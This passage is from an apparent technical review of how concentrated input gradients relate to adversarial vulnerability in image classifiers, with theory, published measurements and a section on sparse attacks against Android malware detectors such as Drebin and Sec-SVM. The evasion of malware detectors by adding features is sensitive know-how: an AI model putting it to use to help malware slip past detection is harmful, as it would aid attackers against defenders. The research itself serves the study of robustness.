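Concentrating the gradient cuts the predicted damage from the l-infinity attack by a factor of ten and raises the predicted damage from the sparse attack by the same factor. Once the sparse attack has changed all 30 active coordinates, further changes do no more damage, but with an even gradient each extra coordinate still adds 0.018. Beyond 303 changed coordinates, about a tenth of the image, the classifier with the even gradient is more vulnerable to the sparse attack too. The damage figures for the sparse attack are also upper limits, because a pixel value of 0.5 can move by at most 0.5 before it leaves the valid range.

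For a gradient with k equal entries and an l2 norm of 1, the dual norm is k^(1/q − 1/2). The exponent is positive when p is above 2, zero at p = 2 and negative when p is below 2. Concentrating the gradient in fewer entries therefore lowers the dual norm in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it in the third.

### Gradient size and gradient shape

The comparison so far gave both gradients the same l2 norm. Giving them the same l1 norm instead changes the conclusion. If the concentrated gradient is scaled up until its l1 norm equals the even gradient's 55.4, its l2 norm is 10.1. FGSM then raises the loss by 1.74 in both cases, but the l2 attack raises it ten times as much for the concentrated gradient as for the even one, and the ten-coordinate attack about a hundred times as much. The claim that concentration protects against l-infinity attacks therefore assumes that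 the gradient does not grow as it concentrates.

The two factors are easy to confuse in linear regression. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) considers a model with a weight of 1 on s features and 0 on the others. Under an lp attack of strength r, its squared-error risk is σ² + r²s^(2/q), where σ² is the noise variance and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attack adds r²s² under an l-infinity bound, r²s under an l2 bound and r² under an l1 bound. A model with fewer active weights looks safer even against l2 attacks, but only because its weight vector is smaller, with an l2 norm of √s. Dividing the added risk by the squared l2 norm gives r²s, r² and r²/s, the same pattern as in the CIFAR-10 example.

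Size also needs something to be compared with. A rise in the loss matters to the attacker only if it changes the predicted class. Let m be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival, and h the gradient of that gap. To first order, the smallest lp change that closes the gap has size

m / ‖h‖_q

Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both m and h by ten, so this distance stays the same, although the loss and its gradient change. If m is 1, an l-infinity attacker needs to move every coordinate by 4.6/255 for the even gradient above and by 46.6/255 for the concentrated one. A sparse attacker who can change coordinates by 1 needs to change 56 of them in the even case and 6 in the concentrated case. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) measures the robustness of linear classifiers by accuracy under FGSM and by l2 distance to the boundary,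 and relates both to norms of the weight vector.

Some defences change both the size and the shape of the gradient. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) places a filter in front of the classifier that writes the image as a sum of N basic patterns and keeps only the K largest terms. For a random linear classifier, the filter cuts the damage from an l-infinity attacker who ignores it to about K/N, and an attacker who knows about it does only slightly better. In the simplest case, where the patterns are single pixels and all weights are equal, keeping 2% of the pixels divides the gradient's l1 norm by 50. A factor of about 7 comes from the smaller l2 norm and another 7 from the lower PR1. The patterns must be localised, because a pattern that covers the whole picture spreads the remaining weight over every pixel again. On handwritten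 3s and 7s at ε = 0.12, the filter raised a linear classifier's accuracy under the informed attack from 0% to 94.62%. That attack assumes that changing the image does not alter which K terms survive, so an attack without this assumption might do better.

### Adversarial changes compared with random noise

A theorem about spiking neural networks connects concentration to vulnerability more directly. Neurons in these networks send all-or-nothing pulses, loosely as biological neurons do. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, compared two quantities, both based on the probability f_y that the network gives to the correct class. Random vulnerability is the average squared change in f_y when every coordinate moves by an independent random amount between −ε and +ε. Adversarial vulnerability is the largest squared change that any such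 movement can produce. For small ε, they proved that

3 ≤ adversarial vulnerability / random vulnerability ≤ 3‖∇f_y‖₀

where ‖∇f_y‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the gradient of f_y.

The proof contains a sharper result than the theorem. Write g for the gradient of f_y. A uniform random number between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, and independent coordinates have no average cross-terms, so random vulnerability is ε²‖g‖₂²/3 to first order. The worst change follows the signs of g and gives ε²‖g‖₁². Dividing one by the other gives

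3‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂² = 3 × PR1

The first-order ratio is therefore exactly three times PR1. The bounds in the theorem follow because PR1 is at least 1 and at most the number of non-zero entries. The ratio is 9,216 for the even CIFAR-10 gradient, 90 for the one with 30 active coordinates, and about 5,870 for Gaussian noise.

The upper bound is much less informative than PR1, because few entries of a real gradient are exactly zero. The gradients (4, −2, 2, 1) and (8.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both have four non-zero entries and so the same upper bound, 12, but their ratios are 9.7 and 3.2. The ratio varies with PR1. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) describes it as growing in proportion to the number of non-zero entries, but only the upper bound does.

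A low ratio does not make a network robust either. The two four-entry gradients have the same l1 norm, so both have an adversarial vulnerability of 81ε². The second has the lower ratio only because its random vulnerability is about three times as high, at 25.2ε² against 8.3ε². Concentration can therefore lower the ratio by raising random vulnerability, without reducing adversarial vulnerability. When training their networks, Liu and colleagues replace the count of non-zero entries with the l1 norm because the count is impractical to minimise. The l1 norm also falls when all the entries of a gradient shrink in proportion, so robustness gained this way need not come from concentration.

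The proof also applies to ordinary networks, and it suits them better than spiking ones. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Researchers train such networks with a smooth "surrogate" derivative, which the theorem treats as the real one. But for a small enough ε, the real output usually does not change.

### Why larger images have more dangerous gradients

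The split into size and shape also explains how vulnerability grows with image resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the average gradient entry shrinks as images grow. Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed that it keeps its magnitude, and so predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to d. The entries shrink because engineers choose a network's random starting weights so that a neuron's output stays at the same scale however many inputs it has. For a neuron with d inputs, this makes the typical weight about 1/√d. The l2 norm of its gradient then does not depend on d, and the l1 norm grows as d × 1/√d = √d.

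They proved that the same holds for a wide class of deep networks before training. The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Each neuron with n inputs multiplies the average square of a path's contribution by 2/n for the weight and by 1/2 for the chance that the neuron is active. Summing over all paths cancels every layer's width except the first, so the average square of the derivative is 1/d.

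The proof assumes that the neurons are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs, and that each is active half the time, independently of the weights. The weights must have mean zero and variance 2/n, be independent between layers, and be uncorrelated when they enter the same neuron. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The result for the l1 norm also needs a symmetry condition, that every pixel reaches the output through equivalent sets of paths. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly, and convolutional networks meet it except at the image borders. Without it, the l2 norm is still independent of d, but some pixels could have much larger derivatives than others. The condition is thus an assumption about how evenly the gradient is spread across pixels. When it holds, PR1 grows in proportion to d while the l2 norm stays constant, so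 the l1 norm grows as √d.

Work on random networks supports this picture of an even gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that the gradient of a wide two-layer network with Gaussian weights is almost a Gaussian vector, so its PR1/d is about 0.64. If trained networks have much more concentrated gradients, the concentration must come from training or the architecture.

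To test whether the prediction holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained networks of similar structure and equal parameter count at each size. The average l1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. PGD training reduced the growth and, when strong enough, removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point.

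Copied pixels carry no new information, so a network could avoid the growth entirely. If it first averaged each block of four copies, each copy would receive a quarter of the original derivative. PR1 would rise fourfold, the l2 norm would halve and the l1 norm would not change. The gradient would spread over more coordinates without making the network more vulnerable to FGSM. Networks with ordinary training did not learn to do this, but those with strong PGD training behaved much as if they had. Average-pooling layers, which replace groups of neurons by their mean, build in some of this averaging. In theory, they shrink the gradient, and networks with them were more robust than others, but less so than predicted.

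Another of their experiments bears on whether size or shape matters more in practice. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with six kinds of regularisation, including PGD training and penalties on the gradient's norm. Vulnerability was almost a function of the average l1 norm alone, whatever the training method. The average l1 and l2 norms were also nearly proportional across these networks, with the same slope for every method. The ratio of the two norms is √PR1, so the gradient's shape must have varied little, and most of the differences in vulnerability came from its size.

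This need not conflict with the sparser gradients that Lunk and colleagues found after adversarial training. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, the rise in Hoyer sparsity they measured would lower the l1 norm by only about 9% if the l2 norm stayed fixed. Their gradients also shrank, so we can't tell from their robustness figures how much gradient size and shape each contributed.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized the images in three datasets and found that robustness generally fell as the images grew. Under most attacks, however, robustness was also poor for very small images, and accuracy on clean images fell at those sizes too. They suspect that networks overfit when the input is tiny. The rule that robustness falls as resolution rises therefore doesn't hold for very small images, but these results don't count against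 it at higher resolutions.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large photographs, which avoids artificial copies. They trained 192 networks at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled 90% of correctly classified pictures. If the l2 norm of the gradient and the score gap both stayed constant, this value would fall 39-fold from the smallest size to the largest. For the most robust networks, it fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures. For undefended convolutional networks on the same two collections, the factor ranged from about 8 to 130. The direction agrees with the theory, but the spread shows that the task and the architecture also matter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open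 whether the main cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the data or the networks.

It is also unclear how much of the theory for untrained networks carries over to trained ones. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) bounds the change in output, and the contribution of the starting weights to this bound shrinks by a constant factor with each training step. But the bound assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, and the loss of a deep network is not strongly convex.

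### Curvature within the permitted region

All these calculations use the gradient at one point, and for untrained networks there is good reason to trust it. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower have adversarial examples at an l2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, and that gradient descent finds them. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step is enough in the two-layer case. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks by proving that they are almost linear over a large region. Extremely deep random networks are an exception, because their output is nearly constant. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random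 Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves a lower bound for any lp norm, showing that an attacker must change the input by at least 1/√d of its norm, up to logarithmic factors.

Bartlett and colleagues start from an inequality that also shows when the linear argument can fail. For a change u, the error of the linear approximation is at most ‖u‖₂ times the largest change in the gradient within a distance ‖u‖₂ of the image. An FGSM change has length ε√d, and its predicted rise is ε√d · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the sign angle. The inequality therefore guarantees a rise only if the gradient changes by less than ‖g‖₂ cos θ. If the gradient's entries are all equal in size, cos θ is 1, so the gradient can change by almost its own length. If 30 entries are large and the rest are tiny but not zero, cos θ is about 0.1, and the guarantee is lost once the gradient changes by about a tenth of its length.

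The linear prediction can be less accurate for a concentrated gradient because FGSM also moves the thousands of coordinates where the gradient is almost zero, and the loss may start to respond once they have moved. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of 0.2 in every coordinate and no interactions between coordinates. At ε = 8/255, curvature then adds ½ × 0.2 × ε² × 3,072, or 0.30, to the loss. For the even gradient, the rise in loss goes from 1.74 to 2.04, which is 17% above the linear prediction. For the concentrated gradient, it goes from 0.17 to 0.47, nearly three times the prediction. The rise is still smaller for the concentrated gradient, but by a factof about four instead of ten. Interactions between pixels could shrink this advantage further or reverse it.

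Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order effects explained most of the vulnerability they measured, even under iterative attacks. But their attacks were at most 0.5% of the pixel range in one set of experiments and 0.08% in the other, compared with 3.1% for the usual 8/255. The first-order approximation is even less certain to hold for sparse attacks, because moving a pixel by the whole brightness range is 32 times the usual l-infinity step. The 1.83 figure for the ten-coordinate attack therefore indicates the direction of the effect but is not a reliable estimate of its size.

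### Masked gradients

The linear argument also fails under gradient masking. If rounding or a flat spot in the loss makes the gradient zero at almost every pixel, both its l1 norm and its PR1 can be low, and the formula predicts little damage even when adversarial examples are close by. Liu and colleagues suggest that a sparse gradient helps because it keeps the image near a local minimum, where gradient-based attacks make no progress. The same would be true under gradient masking, so their explanation supports real robustness only if the loss stays low throughout the permitted region.

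Very confident predictions also make small gradients hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues found that gradients shrank as they added training data, and traced this to predicted probabilities close to 1. They regard the small gradients as a sign of real robustness because their networks had no defensive mechanism. But the cross-entropy gradient vanishes at high confidence whether or not a decision boundary is near, as Croce and Hein showed by rescaling logits. The distance m/‖h‖_q avoids this problem because it uses the score gap instead of the loss.

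In spiking networks, the gradient depends on the choice of surrogate derivative, so the same network and image can give different PR1 values. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the same surrogate used in training can give a false sense of security, so it tries several surrogates on each image. The 2025 study of gradient sparsity in spiking networks checks the gradient's norm to rule out masking. This check can detect a vanishing gradient, but not a gradient of normal size that points in a direction that does not help the attacker.

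## Do the gradients of trained classifiers concentrate on few coordinates?

The gradients of ordinary image classifiers are only mildly concentrated. In the convolutional networks with published figures, they are spread somewhat less evenly across coordinates than Gaussian noise, and in one set of two-layer networks they were spread more evenly. Training against l-infinity attacks makes gradients more concentrated, and larger training attacks appear to increase the effect. Neither training against l2 attacks nor weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, has this effect.

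### Ordinary and adversarial training compared

Lunk and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, both normally and adversarially with several l-infinity budgets ε. They averaged each result over five random seeds and kept the weight decay fixed, so only the budget differed between settings. They measured accuracy on clean images, accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the gradient's average l1 norm over the test set, and its sparsity. They then took the same measurements on ResNet50 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet with different budgets.

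On both datasets, the l1 norm fell as the budget grew, while thresholded sparsity and Hoyer sparsity rose. Results were almost identical across the five seeds. Networks trained with a small budget were about as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones but already had a much lower l1 norm and more near-zero entries, so lost accuracy can't explain those changes. Of the three changes, only the rise in Hoyer sparsity is evidence of concentration.

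Lunk and colleagues give the ResNet scores only as plots, but they give numbers for two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to tell frogs from ships. The training budget was 0.0587, or about 15/255. The last column below converts each Hoyer score into the PR1/d of a single picture with that score.

| Training | Hoyer sparsity | Equivalent PR1/d |
|---|---|---|
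| ordinary | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| ordinary, with weight decay | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| adversarial | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| variant of adversarial training used in their theorem | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Gaussian noise scores 0.21, and wide two-layer networks with random Gaussian weights have almost Gaussian gradients. If the trained networks started from such weights, ordinary training made their gradients more even, lowering the score to 0.12, and adversarial training left the score almost unchanged at 0.20. The gap would then come more from ordinary training evening out the gradients than from adversarial training making them sparse.

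In control experiments on ResNet18, stronger weight decay alone hardly changed the Hoyer score. Adversarial training against l2 attacks changed robust accuracy and the l1 norm of the gradient, but the Hoyer score stayed about the same, falling slightly as the l2 budget grew. The concentration of gradients therefore appears to be specific to training against l-infinity attacks.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) computed the Gini index of the gradient of the predicted class's score in convolutional networks. They used test pictures from Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing, and ImageNette, which consists of photographs from ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. For each dataset, they averaged the index over 1,000 pictures that all the compared networks classified correctly.

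| Dataset and network | Training budget | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 1/255 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The first two budgets equal about 25/255, three times the usual setting for CIFAR-10, and the gain there is about ten times as large as on ImageNette. This fits the trend with budget that Lunk and colleagues found, although the networks and image sizes also differ. The trend may also explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who used far smaller attacks, saw an almost constant ratio of l1 to l2 norm across training methods. The gain also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues found a smaller gain with VGG-16, an older convolutional design.

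They also blurred the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. The Gini index stayed within 0.01 of its value without the blur on all three datasets, even though blurring might be expected to spread the gradient over neighbouring pixels. The concentration therefore doesn't seem to depend on pixel-sized detail in the first layers.

### Pruned networks

Pruning deletes a network's smallest weights, which leaves fewer paths from the pixels to the output and so might make the gradient sparser. Suwal and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette. They trained the network, removed a share of its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained it, then repeated the cycle. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% even with 70% of the weights removed.

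The Gini index of the raw gradient peaked when about 10% of the weights had been pruned, then levelled off and rose no further as another 60% were removed. Suwal and colleagues plot these values without listing them. They describe a plateau under heavy pruning in their results section, but report reduced sparsity in the abstract. Either way, sparse weights don't necessarily produce sparse gradients in a deep network. A pixel in a convolutional network reaches the output through many paths, and most pixels keep some of them after pruning.

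### Why l-infinity training favours sparse gradients

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, where the gradient is proportional to the weight vector w at every picture. With labels y = ±1 and an increasing loss function h, the ordinary loss is h(−y w·x). The worst l-infinity change moves every coordinate by ε against the classifier, so the adversarial loss is

h(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)

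To reach a low loss, the classifier has to overcome a reduction in margin of exactly ε‖w‖₁, for any budget ε. Under an l2 bound, the reduction is ε‖w‖₂.

A small example shows why the choice of norm matters. Suppose that one input differs by 2 between two classes and another by 1, and that the score must differ by 1, so 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights with the smallest l1 norm are (0.5, 0), with no weight on the weaker input. The weights with the smallest l2 norm are (0.4, 0.2), which are proportional to the differences between the classes. PR1 is 1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Each unit of weight adds the same amount to the l1 norm whichever input it is on, so the norm is smallest when all the weight is on the most informative input. The l2 norm barely increases when a small weight is added to a second input, so spreading the weight over both inputs gives a smaller norm.

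Chalasani and colleagues worked out what this does during training. They centred each feature midway between its two class averages and defined its strength a as the average of y times the feature. For a group of features that is independent of all the others once the class is known, they proved that in an average training step

growth of the group's weights ≤ c(a − ε)

where a is the group's average strength in the direction of its weights and c is a non-negative number that is larger when the classifier makes larger errors. If a is smaller than ε, the weights shrink towards zero. With ε = 0.1, for instance, this happens to a pixel whose average brightness lies less than 0.1 from the midpoint in each class. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so weakly informative pixels keep small weights. The independence condition is a strong one for photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually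 have similar values.

Lunk and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Their starting point is a way of rewriting adversarial training. Take two classes labelled 0 and 1, a network output f(x) between 0 and 1, and the loss |f(x) − y|. For a picture of class 0, the attacker raises f to its highest value in the permitted region, so the adversarial loss is

max f = f(x) + (max f − f(x))

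The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the damage the attacker adds. For class 1 the attacker lowers f, and the loss splits the same way. Adversarial training with this loss is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty equal to the average damage.

When ε is small, the damage from an attack of size ε is about ε times the dual norm of f's gradient. Adversarial training therefore penalises the average l1 norm of the gradient for l-infinity attacks and its average l2 norm for l2 attacks. Lunk and colleagues also include weight decay with coefficient λ. In an infinitely wide network, the weight decay term becomes the Barron semi-norm, which is the smallest total weight with which a two-layer network can represent a given function.

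They then let the number of training pictures n and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero in a fixed ratio, α = λ/ε. The budget must not shrink too fast; with as many neurons as pictures, ε = λ = n^(−1/3) is slow enough. Since both penalties vanish in the end, they no longer cost any accuracy, and the network approaches a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. But many classifiers may share that lowest loss. The theorem proves that some sequence of the trained networks converges to one that, among all these, minimises

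average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × Barron semi-norm of f

An artificial dataset with two input coordinates illustrates how the training method affects which boundary is selected. Inside a central square, each point is equally likely to belong to either class, so every decision boundary there is equally accurate. Ordinary training on 1,000 points produced a highly irregular boundary, while l-infinity and l2 training both produced short, simple ones. Inside the square, the l-infinity boundary ran largely parallel to the axes, so the gradient there had only one active coordinate. The l2 boundary ran roughly diagonally, so both coordinates were active.

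### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer. Its training objective matches ordinary adversarial training only for special losses, which do not include cross-entropy. This mismatch may not matter much in practice, since with cross-entropy the two objectives gave similar Hoyer scores on frogs and ships, 0.22 for the theorem's objective and 0.20 for the ordinary one. Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for more classes and for some deep residual networks, but have not proved them.

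The theorem also applies only to networks that minimise the objective exactly or very nearly, and it does not show that gradient descent finds such networks. The networks converge as functions on average over the input space, so the gradient at each individual image need not converge.

A classifier can lower the average l1 norm of its gradients without concentrating them in fewer pixels. It can shrink the gradient everywhere, or it can be flat at most pictures and steep only near the decision boundary. Lunk and colleagues expect the second effect along with sparsity, with zero gradients at many pictures and sparse ones near the boundary.

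The Barron term can work against concentration. For a linear classifier, the limit objective is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. In the two-input example, the solution stays at (0.5, 0) for α up to 1, but for larger α the weaker input regains some weight. In the frog and ship experiment, the ratio was only 0.0055, so the l1 term dominated.

Finally, the theorem covers only the limit as the budget goes to zero, so it does not imply the experimental finding that Hoyer sparsity rises as the budget increases. A larger penalty plausibly has a larger effect, and the threshold at a = ε in linear classifiers also suggests this trend.

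### Attributions and raw gradients

The first broad measurements predate this theory and used attributions instead of gradients. In 2020, Chalasani and colleagues compared ordinary training, l-infinity adversarial training, and ordinary training with an l1 penalty on the weights. They trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regression on two tabular datasets, one describing mushrooms and the other emails, then computed attributions with Integrated Gradients. The figures below are changes in the average Gini index relative to ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

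| Dataset | Adversarial training | l1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.06 (0.8) | +0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.06 (4.7) | +0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.081 (0.57) | +0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom | +0.06 (2.5) | +0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase | +0.17 (0.9) | +0.15 (0.1) |

The weight penalty worked about as well as adversarial training on the tabular data but had little effect on the images. The tabular result is expected for logistic regression, because each input's attribution is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so sparse weights directly give sparse attributions. That direct link is missing in the convolutional networks, as it was in the pruning experiment.

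With DeepSHAP, another attribution method that compares an input with a baseline, the gains from adversarial training were similar, at 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a budget of 1.0 also produced a visible gain. That budget is presumably a small one, one brightness step out of 255, since on a scale from 0 to 1 it would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

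These gains do not translate directly into gains for raw gradients. Bhusal and colleagues measured both on the same networks:

| Dataset | Raw gradient, ordinary → adversarial | Integrated Gradients, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the attribution gain is 0.06, the same as Chalasani and colleagues found, but the raw gradient gain is 0.20. Much of each clothing picture is black, like the baseline, so the attribution index starts high under every training method and has less room to rise. Attribution results therefore understate how much adversarial training changed the gradient on the first two datasets and overstate how concentrated the gradient is to begin with.

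### Do large entries mark the pixels that matter?

A sparse gradient seems to show that the classifier relies on only a few pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether large gradient entries mark useful pixels. They ranked the pixels of every picture by gradient magnitude and made two new datasets, one with only the top k% of each picture's pixels and the other with only the bottom k%. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% network's accuracy from the top-k% network's. A positive difference means that the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class.

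For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. The gradients of an ordinary fully connected network mostly ranked pixels no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST, but did better on photographs of house numbers. Networks trained against l2 or l-infinity attacks gave positive differences on all four datasets, and larger attack budgets gave larger differences. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with gradients of the loss as with gradients of the class score.

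Retraining shows which pixels a new network can use, but the original network may have used different ones. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by building images in which they knew which half mattered. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the digit placed at the top or bottom at random. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and erasing the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks were large on both halves, while those of l2-robust networks were large only on the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks were also large only on the digit.

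Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the gradient at one picture is also large where other pictures carry their signal. They proved that it can occur in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In the simplest case, a picture has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and determines the class, and all the others are zero. Ordinary training can produce a classifier whose gradient has the same magnitude on all five possible signal positions, so its PR1 is 5 although each picture has only one informative input.

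They also trained a network on these data to resist l-infinity attacks of size 0.35, and its gradient was large mainly at the one informative input. Simple arithmetic suggests why. A classifier that adds up the five inputs is easy to fool, because moving each by 0.35 changes the sum by 1.75, more than the signal of 1. A robust classifier can ignore the first 0.35 of every input and count only the excess. After the attack the signal is still at least 0.65, which leaves an excess of 0.30, and the other inputs contribute nothing. On the unaltered image, this classifier's gradient is nonzero only at the informative input.

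Here, training concentrates the gradient by dropping inputs that are uninformative in the given picture, whereas in linear classifiers it drops inputs that are weak in every picture.

However, two results from different networks suggest that robust training can move the gradient to more relevant pixels without concentrating it on fewer of them. Networks trained against l2 attacks passed the retraining test on photographs, but l2 training left the Hoyer score of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 unchanged or slightly lower.

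### How concentrated ordinary gradients are

The Gini figures can be turned into limits on PR1. For any vector,

PR1/d ≤ (9/8) × (1 − Gini)

The two sides are almost equal when some entries are zero and the magnitudes of the others are evenly spaced from zero upwards. Because the right-hand side is a straight line in the Gini index, the limit also holds for averages over many pictures. Applied to the raw gradients that Bhusal and colleagues measured, it gives these upper limits on the average PR1/d:

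| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| ImageNette | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Gaussian noise has a PR1/d of 0.64, so the ordinary gradients in all three cases are more concentrated than noise. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the limits correspond to about 1,760 effective coordinates out of 3,072 after ordinary training and about 1,110 after adversarial training. Whether ordinary gradients are more concentrated than noise depends on the network, though, because those of the ordinary two-layer networks for frogs and ships are less concentrated, with a PR1/d of roughly 0.78.

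The Gini index gives no useful lower limit on PR1. A gradient with 49% of its total absolute value in one pixel and the rest spread evenly also has a Gini index of 0.49, but its PR1 is about 4. Ruling out such cases requires knowing what share of the total is in the largest entries.

*Prior Convictions* (2018), a study of attacks that can query a classifier but can't see its gradient, tested this on one network, an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier called Inception v3. If the gradient were sparse, compressed sensing could reconstruct it from few queries. The study therefore plotted how much of the gradient's l2 weight the largest k coordinates held at 5,000 random pictures. It found no significant sparsity in pixels, in wavelets (localised wave patterns of different sizes) or in patterns fitted to the data by principal component analysis. Such curves need a baseline, since even in Gaussian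 noise the largest tenth of the entries hold about 44% of the squared l2 norm.

The evidence for ordinary photograph classifiers is consistent with a gradient that is spread unevenly over a large part of the image, with no small group of pixels dominating.

The Hoyer scores for ResNets trained with different l-infinity or l2 budgets, the Gini values for pruned networks, and the curves for Inception v3 are still available only as plots. Mehouachi and Jabari track PR1 during fast adversarial training, but none of these studies reports PR or PR1 for an ordinary network. Most of the measurements also use the gradient of a class score at clean images, not the loss gradient that attacks follow.

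## Does concentration predict how well a classifier withstands attack?

How concentration relates to robustness depends on the attack. Android malware detectors that base their decisions evenly on many features tend to resist sparse attacks better, as the linear theory predicts. For l-infinity attacks on images, networks with sparser gradients often have higher robust accuracy, but their gradients are usually smaller too, and the published experiments don't separate the two effects. Several of these experiments use spiking networks, where an attack may fail only because the computed gradient it relies on is inaccurate.

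### Sparse attacks on malware detectors

Malware detection is a natural setting for sparse attacks because an attacker can change only a few features of a malicious app without breaking it. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) studied a detector called Drebin. It represents each app as a list of ones and zeros showing which of more than a million possible features the app has, such as permissions, network addresses and calls to sensitive functions. A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features present, plus a constant, and flags the app if the total is zero or more.

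The attacker in these experiments may add features but not remove them. Adding an unused permission or code that never runs leaves the app's behaviour unchanged, but deleting code might break it. The attack budget is the number of added features, up to 50.

Earlier researchers had already tried to protect such detectors by evening out their weights. One result was Sec-SVM, a variant of the linear support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary SVM minimises

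½‖w‖₂² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

where f(x) is the app's score, y is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps, and C sets the price of errors. Sec-SVM adds a limit on the magnitude of every single weight. Melis and colleagues typically ended up with a limit of 0.25. One added feature can then lower the score by at most 0.25, so an app with a score of 5 stays flagged after any 20 additions. In their tests, attackers had to add more than 20 features on average to evade Sec-SVM. It detected slightly less malware than the other classifiers when nobody attacked it.

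Melis and colleagues compared Sec-SVM with an ordinary linear SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and a non-linear SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. They used two collections of about 130,000 apps each, one also called Drebin and a newer one called Tesseract. For each app they computed the raw gradient of the score, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient*Input, which multiplies each gradient entry by the feature's value and so assigns zero to absent features. Their baseline for Integrated Gradients was an app with no features, so for linear classifiers it gives the same result as Gradient*Input.

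They measured evenness in two ways. If F(k) is the share of the total magnitude held by the k largest of m values, then

E1 = 2/(m − 1) × (m − Σ F(k))

E2 = ‖r‖₁ / (m‖r‖∞)

where r is the vector of attributions. For magnitudes of 4, 2, 2 and 1, E1 is 0.67 and E2 is 0.56. Both reach 1 when all values are equal. E1 is the Gini index in another form, since it equals 1 − Gini × m/(m − 1). E2 compares the average magnitude with the largest one and ignores how the rest are distributed.

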